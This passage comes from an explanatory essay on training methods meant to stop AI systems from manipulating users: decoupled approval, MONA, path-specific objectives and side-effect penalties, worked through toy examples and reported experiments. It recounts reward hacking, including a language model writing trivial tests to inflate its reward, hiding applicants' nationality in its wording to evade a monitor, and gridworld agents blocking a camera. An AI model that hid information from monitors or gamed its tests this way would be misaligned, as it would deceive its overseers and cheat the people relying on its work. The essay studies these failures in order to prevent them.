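To start with a simplified version, let both Bobs score doing nothing at 0. Natural Bob scores showing the content at −100 and influenced Bob scores it at 100. The average feedback on showing it is

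100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100.

This is positive only if p is above 1/2, so the average update makes the system more likely to show the content when p is above 1/2 and less likely when p is below it.

In the original payoffs, doing nothing scores 10 from natural Bob and −100 from influenced Bob, for an average of 10 − 110p. Showing the content now comes out ahead when

200p − 100 > 10 − 110p,

which means that p is above 11/31, or about 0.35.

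| Probability of showing the content | Average feedback on showing it | Average feedback on doing nothing | Lead of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −80 | −1 | −79 |
| 0.3 | −40 | −23 | −17 |
| 0.4 | −20 | −34 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −45 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 80 | −89 | 169 |

If corruption were query-independent, the last column would be −110 in every row, since that is natural Bob's view. Instead, influencing Bob adds 200 to his score for the content and subtracts 110 from his score for doing nothing.

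Without decoupling, the system always asks about what it has just done. After it shows the content, influenced Bob gives 100, and after it does nothing, natural Bob gives 10. Showing the content scores 90 more whatever the value of p, so training favours it from any starting point, as long as the system tries it occasionally. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that ratings given afterwards make manipulating Bob optimal even for a system that acts only once.

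Decoupling therefore gives Bob some protection, but how much depends on how often the system shows the content at the start of training. A system that starts by picking between the two actions at random has p = 1/2, which is above the threshold, so training will tend to push it towards always showing the content. If only one of the system's twenty possible messages is persuasive, picking at random gives a starting p of 0.05, and training pushes it down.

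Uesato and colleagues suggest that the guarantees might survive, with high probability, if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at every step, but they leave the proof to future work. The example supports this for influence that wears off at once, but real persuasion often lasts longer. Suppose that Bob, once influenced, returns to his natural state only one time in ten when the system does nothing, and that the system cannot see which state he is in. He then spends much more of his time influenced, and the threshold drops from about 35% to about 5%.

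A simpler remedy might be to ask Bob before acting, so that no message can affect its own score. Uesato and colleagues use this arrangement to explain the intuition behind their method but consider it impractical because a person would have to respond at every step. It also would not fully protect Bob, because he would still judge today's message in the state yesterday's message left him in. According to Carroll and colleagues, if the system can see his state, the best one-step policy is to leave natural Bob alone and keep showing the content to influenced Bob.

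The formal model also may not count Bob's new opinion as corruption, because it lets the true answer δ(s, k) depend on the state s. If the state includes Bob's cognitive state, then once he has been influenced, his approval of the content counts as true feedback, and the theorem gives no reason to discount it. Designers who want to count it as corruption have to decide which of Bob's views is the real one. With the blocks in REALab, the real feedback is easy to identify because the researchers know what score the network sent.

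### Approval has to be accurate and far-sighted

The other main assumption is that the user knows the environment well enough that the action they approve of most at each step is the best one in the long run. In Unlock Door, the approving network knew this fairly well because it had already learned the task from true rewards, but a person has to forecast the long-term results of each action.

Decoupling makes the forecast harder because the approver has to imagine what would have followed an action that nobody took, whereas they could at least see what followed if they were rating an action after it happened. They also need to know what the agent would do next. Uesato and colleagues point out that approval should ideally reflect how well an action works given the agent's current abilities, and that the approver would have to keep adjusting as the agent learns. For example, starting a difficult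 topic may be a good choice for an experienced tutor and a bad one for a tutor who cannot finish explaining it.

People would probably find it easier to judge large actions, such as "teach fractions today", than individual words or movements. But a large action can contain a sequence of smaller ones, including the steps needed to tamper. Uesato and colleagues give this as a reason to keep decoupling even when a myopic agent would otherwise have little opportunity to tamper.

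When an action mainly affects the approver, they have to forecast their own future opinions. Natural Bob can do this in the example, since he objects to the content even assuming he will later like it. Real users may not realise that a series of conversations will change their minds. Even if they do, they have to decide how much weight to give their later opinions, which the word "accurate" does not specify.

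### MONA and language models

The closest successor for language models is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It keeps the one-step optimization and the far-sighted approval but drops the separate query, so the overseer scores the action the agent proposes or takes. The overseer estimates how much the action will help later on, but must not base that estimate on the action's observed consequences.

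*MONA* distinguishes single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps together. Converting Bob for the sake of his later scores is a multi-step hack, because showing him the content loses 100 points at first and the gain comes only in later steps. One-step optimization removes the reason to accept that initial loss.

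The researchers tested MONA in three settings, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated judge scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. It got a high measured reward, but its code did badly on tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, it got less measured reward but wrote better code.

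In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality label sharply reduced its score. With MONA, the same change made little difference, and the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

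The third setting was Camera Dropbox, a small gridworld where the agent is supposed to push only one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera, but a fully myopic agent did not.

A variation on the loan experiment is the most relevant to people. The researchers gave the rewritten application to a second, frozen model, let that model decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval score, instead of asking an overseer whether the application looked useful. Hacking returned. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions changed with the tone. The second model had not trained with the agent and had no stake in the outcome, but wording could still sway it, as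 it can sway a human approver.

For this reason, *MONA* ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. Near the safe end, the overseer predicts whether an action will help. Further along, the overseer relies on a prediction from a market or a research team, whose members may foresee a high reward without noticing that it comes from a hack. Next, the overseer finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result, which rewards an agent for nudging the overseer into unknowingly completing a hack. At the far end, the overseer waits for the real outcome, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

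Rewarding actions for approval instead of outcomes can rule out good actions that the overseer does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who could not see the point of such a move would not have approved it. A tutoring system might likewise lose good methods if the teachers who approve its lessons do not foresee the benefits.

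In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced MONA's exactly calculated approval with a learned score. The score was the difference between the outputs of two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. In the data released with the original experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5%, while MONA with exact approval produced no hacking and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The best run with the learned score also had no hacking, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

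This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations used a single random seed. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, and that with longer training it could either become competent or start hacking.

Heath also suggests recommender systems as a future test, because a recommender that slowly shifts users' tastes to increase engagement is carrying out a multi-step hack. A short horizon suits that problem, but Heath thinks the hard part is building an approval signal that measures real value to the user instead of engagement.

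MONA does not prevent persuasion that works in a single step. *MONA* concludes from its incentive analysis that the agent can still gain by manipulating whoever gives the approval, for example by making an action look more promising than it is. The paper gives flattery as a case the method cannot solve, since one pleasing answer is enough to earn a high rating. Language models trained on user ratings do flatter users in practice. As a safeguard, the paper proposes making each step too small to do unacceptable harm. But the natural step in a conversation is one reply, and the example of Bob assumes that one exposure is enough to change him.

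### Clickbait and the one-step horizon

One-step optimization can change people even when the system gains nothing from the change. This happens in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, where a recommender serves either news or clickbait at each step.

The horizon matters, as in this made-up example. Suppose a trusting user gives 2 points for news and 3 for clickbait, while a disillusioned user gives 1 for news and 0 for clickbait. Seeing clickbait once disillusions the user for good.

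| Behaviour over ten steps | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Take the best single step each time (clickbait once, then news) | 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 |
| Serve news every time | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Plan over all ten steps (news nine times, then clickbait) | 9 × 2 + 3 = 21 |

The one-step system serves clickbait immediately because clickbait earns 3 points and news earns 2. It ends up eight points behind a system that serves only news, but those losses fall outside its horizon. The ten-step planner avoids clickbait until the end, when no steps remain for the damage to affect. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

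This is the reverse of Bob's case, where a longer horizon made influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues also point out that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic.

Far-sighted approval could correct the clickbait system if the approver foresaw the disillusionment and rated clickbait lower because of it. A click cannot provide this kind of approval, because it records only what appealed to the user at that moment. Someone else, perhaps a person the system has not reached, could judge the recommendations, but they would have to predict how this user will react. If they miss the effect, the system serves the clickbait and the user loses trust, even though its objective does not reward causing that loss.

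## Can an AI be trained to ignore its effect on a person's mind?

A path-specific objective lets an agent change a person's mind but gives it no credit for what follows from the change. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) designed it for parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, which they call delicate state. Political beliefs are their main example. They call the rest of the world robust state, which includes things designers can put directly into the reward, such as the bandwidth a video service uses.

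A state can be hard to reward for several reasons. There may be no ethical ranking of its possible values, or designers may be unable to write one down. A penalty may be impossible to enforce, because an agent that alters its reward function can delete the penalty for altering it. Sometimes the law forbids the reward, as it might for a trading system rewarded for moving a market price.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function does not solve the problem, because the agent may still gain by changing it. For example, the click-maximizing recommender can get more clicks by changing its users' opinions.

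### Cutting the paths

Let S_t be the robust state at time t and Z_t the delicate state. Normally the agent's action affects both, and each affects the other at the next step. For the agent's calculations, Farquhar and colleagues delete every arrow that runs into the delicate state from the agent's actions or from the robust state. They keep the arrows that run out of it, so a person's opinions still influence their clicks. The agent then chooses an action as follows:

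1. It takes some default action, such as doing nothing, and assumes a policy for its own later steps.
2. It works out how the delicate state would develop after the default action.
3. For each action it is considering, it predicts how the robust state would develop if the delicate state followed the course from step 2.
4. It picks the action with the highest predicted return.

Write U(a, z) for the return when the agent takes action a and the delicate state follows the course z, and let Z_a be the course that action a would really produce. A standard agent maximizes the expected value of

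U(a, Z_a).

With a path-specific objective and default action d, it maximizes the expected value of

U(a, Z_d).

Z_d is the same whichever action the agent is considering. In the edited diagram, no path runs from the action through the delicate state to the return, so the path test rules out an instrumental control incentive. But the effects represented by the deleted arrows still exist in the real world, where the agent carries out a policy optimized as if it could not affect anyone's mind.

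This removes the assistant's incentive to raise Charlie's drinking target, which arose because his preferences were not private. If the default is to leave him alone, his simulated target stays at two units whatever the assistant says. The assistant therefore predicts that he will drink one unit whether or not it makes him anxious, so making him anxious neither raises nor lowers its reward. Because the assistant is indifferent, some unrelated advantage could still lead it to make him anxious.

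Bob does less well. Each decision starts from his actual cognitive state, which also determines his score for the current step. The system therefore leaves natural Bob alone but never stops showing influenced Bob the conspiracy content, as a one-step system would. Predicting later steps doesn't change this, because the content affects only Bob's mind and the objective excludes that effect.

### What would the person have been like otherwise?

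Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the course the delicate state would have taken.

| Estimate | How it works | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate the delicate state under a trusted default policy | Designers can simulate the whole system well |
| State baseline | Apply a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself | Designers know its natural trend |
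| Fixed state | Hold the delicate state at its recorded value | Designers expect it to change little |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and regard the other two as heuristics. Whichever baseline designers choose, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under consideration, or the incentive returns. It also must not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, or the usual guarantees of convergence no longer apply.

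With a person, much of the moral judgment lies in choosing the default policy. A news recommender's default could be random articles, the newest articles or no articles at all, and a reader would probably end up with different opinions under each. None of these defaults obviously shows how the reader's opinions would develop naturally. Using the fixed state avoids the choice by assuming that the person would not have changed, which is plausible over a ten-minute session but much less so over a year.

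### The barging example

In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is slow and earns little reward. A person is standing on the short route, next to a river, and the agent can push them into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
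| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges, takes the short way and collects a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues use the fixed-state estimate for the path-specific agent, so it calculates as if the person will stay on the path. In that calculation, barging would not open the short way, which is therefore worth 0. The agent takes the long way for a reward of 1.

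A penalty of 11 for barging would also have worked, leaving the standard plan with a total of −1. The penalty is easy to write in this example, but Farquhar and colleagues use it only as a check, since they intend their method for cases where nobody can write one.

They then have the agent act at random one time in ten, so it occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident. The person's recorded position is now the river, so the agent takes the short way and collects 10. Its average return rises to 1.43, while its average with the hidden penalty is 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since the agent responds to the world as it is, and refusing the short way after the accident would not help anyone.

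This behavior is harder to accept when the delicate state is a person's mind. A recommender that accidentally radicalized a reader would keep serving the radicalized reader, just as the system keeps serving influenced Bob. The objective would also not reward it for undoing the damage, because any benefit from restoring the reader's earlier views would come through the delicate state.

### The recommendation experiment

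The larger test uses a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a paper on how learning systems change the people they learn from. In the simulation, a recommender picks a type of article for each user and tries to predict what the user will click. Users who like what they see visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever type of article they see. Krueger and colleagues based this growing interest on the illusory truth effect, in which exposure to a claim makes it seem more accurate.

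Each recommender is trained only to predict the current click, so training should give it no incentive to make users more predictable. But Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A recommender whose users have become predictable scores well and gets copied. With this selection step, predictions improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change in interests appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%.

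This matters for any fix that relies on a short horizon. In another of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step, so an agent that counts only the present should defect. Simple learners did, but population-based training often produced cooperators. Q-learning with no weight on future rewards also kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The Q-learner rarely explored, so its previous move usually matched its current one. It therefore mostly received the rewards for repeated cooperation (0) and repeated defection (−½), which made cooperation look better even though defecting scores more in any single step.

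Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner changes its users, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive. Context swapping brought the prisoner's dilemma agents close to the intended behaviour in most settings, but it did not work well in the recommendation simulation.

Farquhar and colleagues reran that simulation with 10 user types, 10 article types and 20 environments, for 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds. They treated users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may try to win loyalty by being good. They changed only the score that decides which recommenders get copied, leaving each recommender's ordinary learning as it was. The new score used simulated preferences instead of those the recommender had helped create. For the policy baseline, the simulated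 preferences were those users would have developed under random recommendations.

All three estimates reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping seemed to work early on because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and caused more drift.

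Preferences still drifted under every method. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation always grow to like what they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift, even if it is built only to predict clicks, because it repeatedly shows each user the same type of article.

The experiment is good evidence that the method removes a motive when designers can compute the alternative history exactly, as they could here with the simulator. It provides little evidence about how much drift the method would prevent among real readers, because Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the environment by hand. Farquhar and colleagues concede that they have no measure of which preferences would be desirable, so less drift from the starting point is only a rough stand-in for less harm.

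### Removing the motive leaves the influence

An agent with no motive to change someone may still change them, and it is different from an agent with a motive to keep them the same. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to remove the motive because this leaves people free to change their minds after hearing a good argument. That avoids a problem with the frozen reward functions, which gave the robot in the cooking game a reason to keep the cook away from the onions. If the cook's taste is treated as delicate state, the robot gains nothing from the effect that blocking the onions has on that taste.

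Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as an agent that does not intend to affect the delicate state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) supports this reading with a formal definition of intention, and proves that intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion. Intention matters when people assign blame, but it matters less to a reader who has ended up with opinions they would once have rejected, since the recommender's lack of intent does not make that reader any better off.

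Whether the method keeps people safe therefore depends on stability, which means that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily with the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it at random. They also borrow an example from computer security, where making users type a project's name before deleting it prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. Their method suits things that are already protected against accidents but not against attacks.

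They argue that several earlier fixes make the same assumption without stating it, because those fixes are special cases of a path-specific objective.

| Earlier fix | How it sets the delicate state |
|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimization | Fixed state: the reward function stays as it is now |
| Recommender scored on predicted clicks | Fixed state: a frozen model of the user's preferences |
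| Decoupled approval | Policy baseline, with a second sample from the agent's own policy as the default |
| Context swapping | Roughly a policy baseline, using copies of the world that other learners have shaped |

The comparison explains some earlier failures. Derek's unhappiness as a poet and the clickbait user's disillusionment were both side effects, so changing the system's motives would not have prevented them. It also explains why decoupled approval protected Bob only while the system rarely showed him conspiracy content. The default there is the agent's own policy, so once the system shows the content often, the Bob who supplies the comparison is usually influenced too. If the default were doing nothing, a Bob who started out natural would always supply natural Bob's view. But someone would have to find out what that view is after the system has changed it.

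Farquhar and colleagues identify two faults in context swapping. Learners eventually return to the same copies, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. The copies also diverge, so a learner's comparison world stops resembling the users it serves.

It is often fair to assume that a reward function stored in software is stable, because a program's weights do not usually change as a side effect of the agent's other actions. A person's mind is not isolated in this way, and reading, talking and buying things can all affect it.

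### When two parts of a mind change together

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, argue that the method can fail even to remove manipulation from the agent's behaviour. They criticise the recommender that Carey and colleagues proposed, which scores posts by the clicks a user would have given with their original opinions. In their example, a mobile game makes money by selling weapons, and its matching system can pair a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the difference in weapons and buys an expensive one.

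Suppose designers protect the player's ranking of the weapons. The system now predicts purchases as if the player still held their original ranking, "everything else being equal". The game offers a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive sword that works equally well. Losing to either sword teaches the player the same thing about fighting, that swords are useful. Only the player's ranking differs between the two cases, so restoring the original ranking removes the gain from using the flashy sword.

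Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. The player who loses to it comes to overrate maces, but also starts to learn how to use one. The system never meets a player who has learned about maces from such a match and kept the original ranking. Two explanations fit its data equally well:

- Players buy the mace because they rank it higher. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that they will buy the longsword, and the fix works.
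- Players buy the mace because they have learned to use it. Restoring the ranking then changes nothing in the prediction, and the system goes on pushing the mace.

More data might include a few players who learned about the mace without coming to overrate it. Armstrong and Gorman warn that these players may be unusual. One might be an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the system would then base its treatment of everyone on that artist.

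Farquhar and colleagues conclude more broadly that a delicate state that carries information about the agent's reward may shift systematically even when the agent has no incentive to shift it. They imagine a user who would be radicalized by the content they find most interesting under their current worldview. A system that serves the most interesting content would radicalize this user even if it had no incentive to do so.

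We can quantify this with an example from the discussion under Armstrong and Gorman's post. A recommender lines up five posts for a user, who leaves at the first one they do not click. The user clicks each cat post with probability 50%. They click the first panda post with probability 40%, but clicking it makes them love pandas, so they click every later panda post. The last column below uses 60% instead of 40% for the first panda post.

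| Expected clicks | Five cat posts | Five panda posts (40%) | Five panda posts (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the change in taste | 0.97 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| With taste held at its original value | 0.97 | 0.66 | 1.38 |

At 40%, a standard recommender shows pandas in order to create a panda lover, while the path-specific one shows cats, as intended. At 60%, pandas are the better choice even for the user's original taste, so both recommenders show them. The user's taste then shifts toward pandas just as much with either recommender, even though the path-specific one has no incentive to shift it.

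In their reply to Armstrong and Gorman, the researchers behind the path test agreed that an agent can still influence something it has no control incentive over, especially when that thing is statistically linked to the reward. They added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than that, because with such a link the agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, later defined a further category, impact incentives, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence serves the agent's goal or is a side effect.

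### Can beliefs be separated from clicks, purchases and health?

A path-specific objective requires separating what is delicate from what is not. Farquhar and colleagues admit that it is often unclear how to divide up the real world, and that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical question. For a recommender, the division at least looks easy, with opinions counted as delicate and clicks not. Clicks are observable, and users with given opinions click on some posts more than others.

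This line is harder to draw when an assistant helps people by telling them things. Suppose a patient does not know that their medicine works only if they take it with food. If the patient's beliefs are treated as delicate and silence is the default, the simulated patient never learns this fact. Their predicted health is then the same whether or not the assistant mentions it, so the assistant gets no reward for useful, true advice. The objective removes the incentive to inform the patient for the same reason it removes the incentive to frighten Charlie, which is that both actions work through the person's mind.

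Designers might respond by protecting only part of the mind, for instance the patient's values but not their factual beliefs. Armstrong and Gorman's argument applies to this fix. Both of their variables, the ranking and the knowledge of how to fight, are in the player's head, and one experience changes both. Learning that a food is unhealthy may likewise make someone want it less. A system that earns credit for changing beliefs could use a belief to change a desire, and its data might never show one changing without the other.

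Another response is to protect more variables. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post applied the same construction to the player's knowledge as well as their ranking, but pointed out that each extra protected variable leaves the system less able to raise purchases. Anyone who wanted to protect everything, the commenter added, could simply choose opponents with a random number generator. That might be a good outcome for a game shop, but a tutor or therapist that chose its words at random would be useless.

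Health poses the opposite problem, because the mind is hard to separate from the rest of a person's health. A fitness coach that helps someone sleep better also improves their mood, which is part of their cognitive state. If mood is treated as delicate, the coach gets credit for the extra sleep but not for the exercise that follows from feeling better. The objective still works, but it undervalues good advice, and more so the more closely mood and health are linked.

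### Estimating a person who never existed

Even with an agreed line between the delicate and robust states, computing the objective requires knowing what would have happened if the robust state had responded to the agent's action and the delicate state had not. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments generally cannot reveal this for effects that take more than one step.

Suppose a coach's message gets someone to start running. The running improves their health next month, but it also changes their self-image, which affects how much they run later. If self-image is delicate, the coach's score depends on how healthy the person would be if they had started running but their self-image had developed as though they had not. A randomized trial that compares people who got the message with people who did not cannot observe this, because no one in it both starts running and has the self-image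 of someone who didn't. The problem arises because running affects later health both through a path that the objective keeps and through one that it cuts.

Carey makes the same point about the recommender. No one can observe what a user would click on if their opinions had not changed, because their clicks reflect the opinions they have now.

One of Farquhar and colleagues' two answers is that further assumptions can fill the gap. Designers can build the required independence into a simulator, and milder assumptions may at least allow them to bound the effect. Carey adds that *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives one set of assumptions under which past interactions reveal how users' preferences change.

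The other answer does not require the estimate to be accurate. Any estimate that the agent's action cannot affect removes the path through the delicate state. A recommender with a badly wrong estimate of a reader's natural opinions will recommend worse articles, but it still gains nothing by changing the reader's opinions.

This answer is correct for an agent that calculates with the edited diagram. It is less reassuring for an agent that learns to predict from data, because the system in the mace example also had a fixed estimate of the player's ranking and learned to bypass it by using the player's knowledge as a proxy. A wrong estimate makes the system perform less well, but errors in the rest of its model can bring back the behaviour the method was meant to remove.

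### Is political opinion stable?

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable. They reason that most people can think critically and independently while influences pull them in many directions, and that political preferences already withstand pressure from people competing to change them. They offer this as a hypothesis, without evidence. They also say that stability is a matter of degree, and that it seems impossible to prove, though one bad outcome can disprove it.

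The argument from competing influences is reasonable when a person has many newspapers, parties and friends, because if each pushes a little in its own direction, much of the pressure may cancel out. But when a single recommender serves a large share of what someone reads, its effects can all point the same way, because it keeps selecting for the same thing. In terms of the puzzle box, a recommender trained on clicks presses wherever the user responds rather than at random, and it may press there thousands of times, though its training has nothing to do with opening the box.

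Some evidence also counts against assuming that beliefs in general are stable. Krueger and colleagues cite research in which exposure to a fake news story made people rate it as more accurate. This effect can occur without anyone intending it. The finding does not refute the hypothesis, because rating one story as more accurate is a much smaller change than adopting a different political outlook. A person may hold a party loyalty firmly while their beliefs about particular events shift easily.

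Carey, who helped develop the method, wrote two years later that it "remains an open question" when a variable will withstand unintentional influence, for all the examples he discusses, including users' opinions. Designers who rely on a path-specific objective would therefore need to test whether political opinions are stable under the particular system they plan to deploy, among the people who will use it and for as long as they will use it.

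## Do penalties for side effects cover changes in people?

An impact measure penalizes an agent for changing the world, whether or not the agent gains from the change. A path-specific objective only removes the motive for changing someone's mind and relies on that mind being stable. An impact measure could therefore deter a recommender from radicalizing its readers by accident. Whether it does depends on which changes the designers measure and which baseline they compare the world with.

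Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the reward at each step a general form:

task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the state that follows the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is designed so that a large enough task reward can outweigh it. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because there is no other way to make one, but will walk around a vase in its path, because it can usually cross the room without breaking it.

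### Lost states and lost goals

Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become for the agent to reach other states. Let N be the number of steps the agent takes to get from state x to state y. The reachability R(x; y) is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A state one step away has reachability γ, and a state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. The penalty is

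d(s; s′) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The penalty is averaged over states, so it grows with the damage. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. If the discount factor γ is below 1, a state that takes longer to reach counts as a partial loss. In the undiscounted version (γ = 1), only irreversible changes bring a penalty.

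Attainable utility preservation uses goals in place of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside its main one. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent could collect in future if it took action a in state s, with later reward discounted. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

the sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

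Turner and colleagues divide this by the total the agent could collect after doing nothing, then multiply the result by a weight λ. They do not assume that the set includes the designers' true goal. They reason that goals overlap, so an agent that breaks factory equipment becomes worse at many of them, probably including the one its designers intended. In one of their gridworlds, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect.

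The absolute value means gains in ability count as well as losses. Otherwise an agent could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on makes it better at almost everything.

Two of the five gridworlds in *Conservative Agency* contain a person. In one, the agent removes a pacing human from the board if it bumps into them. In the other, it can block a pallet on its way to a human. The full version of the method passed all five tests, but these humans have no beliefs or preferences that an agent could change. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) found that existing work studied a single agent's effects on its environment. The survey left the effects of recommender and decision-support systems on people's health and cognitive ability to future research.

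### Three baselines and two conveyor belts

Researchers have mainly used three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues built two small environments to show how the choice can go wrong. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent has to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly with or without touching the sushi. Eating sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

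In the second, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a departure for as long as it stays whole. The agent can collect its 50 points and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting.

| Baseline, with discounted relative reachability | Leaves the sushi alone? | Keeps the vase safe after rescuing it? |
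|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes |
| Inaction | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes |

Undiscounted relative reachability also passed both tests with the inaction baseline. The agent can undo taking the vase off the belt, so there was no penalty to offset.

The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. By the time it breaks, the comparison world also has a vase on the belt, so the vase breaks there too and the comparison misses the damage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare inaction rollouts, which simulate both worlds forward with the agent doing nothing in either.

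The experiments used a perfect model of each environment to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact form of relative reachability is impractical beyond gridworlds because it compares every pair of states.

### How large is the penalty for influencing Bob?

In the example of Bob, the system can always move him between the two states in either direction in one step. The undiscounted relative reachability penalty is therefore zero for every action, so the system converts Bob just as it would with no penalty.

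Discounting helps only a little. The table below gives the unweighted penalty for an influenced Bob when the baseline is a natural Bob. The last column gives the weight β that would cancel the 90 points per step the system gains by converting him.

| When the system does nothing, influenced Bob | Penalty with γ = 1 | Penalty with γ = 0.99 | Weight needed with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to his natural state at once | 0 | 0.005 | 18,000 |
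| Returns one time in ten | 0 | 0.046 | About 2,000 |
| Never returns | 0.5 | 0.5 | 180 |

For comparison, Krakovna and colleagues tried weights of up to 300 in environments where completing the task earned 50 points. At weights like these, the penalty would deter a permanent conversion but not one that Bob gets over in ten steps on average.

Even when the influence is permanent, the penalty's effect depends on the baseline. With a weight of 300 and the inaction baseline, the system loses 150 points at every step Bob stays influenced, so converting him never scores better than doing nothing. With the stepwise baseline, which prevents offsetting, the system loses 150 points only once, because from then on Bob would stay influenced even if it did nothing. Showing him the content throughout then beats doing nothing over four or more steps, compared with three or more when there is no penalty.

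Attainable utility preservation penalizes a change in a person only if the change affects what the agent can do. If the auxiliary rewards describe only the outside world and Bob's opinions have no effect on it, the agent gets no penalty for changing them. For example, an agent can stack boxes equally well whatever Bob believes. If his new opinions made him obey or obstruct the agent, its abilities would change and it would get a penalty.

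Designers could add auxiliary rewards about Bob's mind, such as one point for each step he is natural and, separately, one point for each step he is influenced. If the agent shows him the content, it then loses one step of the first reward and gains one step of the second. Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996, which means the agent looks roughly 250 steps ahead, so one step hardly matters. The scaled penalty is 0.004 before multiplying by λ, which they set to 0.67 by default.

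Including Bob's mind in the measure also brings back the problem with the sushi. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, and a conversation with a friend would change his mind for good. If the baseline is the starting state, the system would be penalized from that conversation onwards, and it could avoid the penalty by keeping the two apart. A measure intended to limit influence would reward the system for preventing Bob from changing his mind.

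### Silence, gossip and teaching

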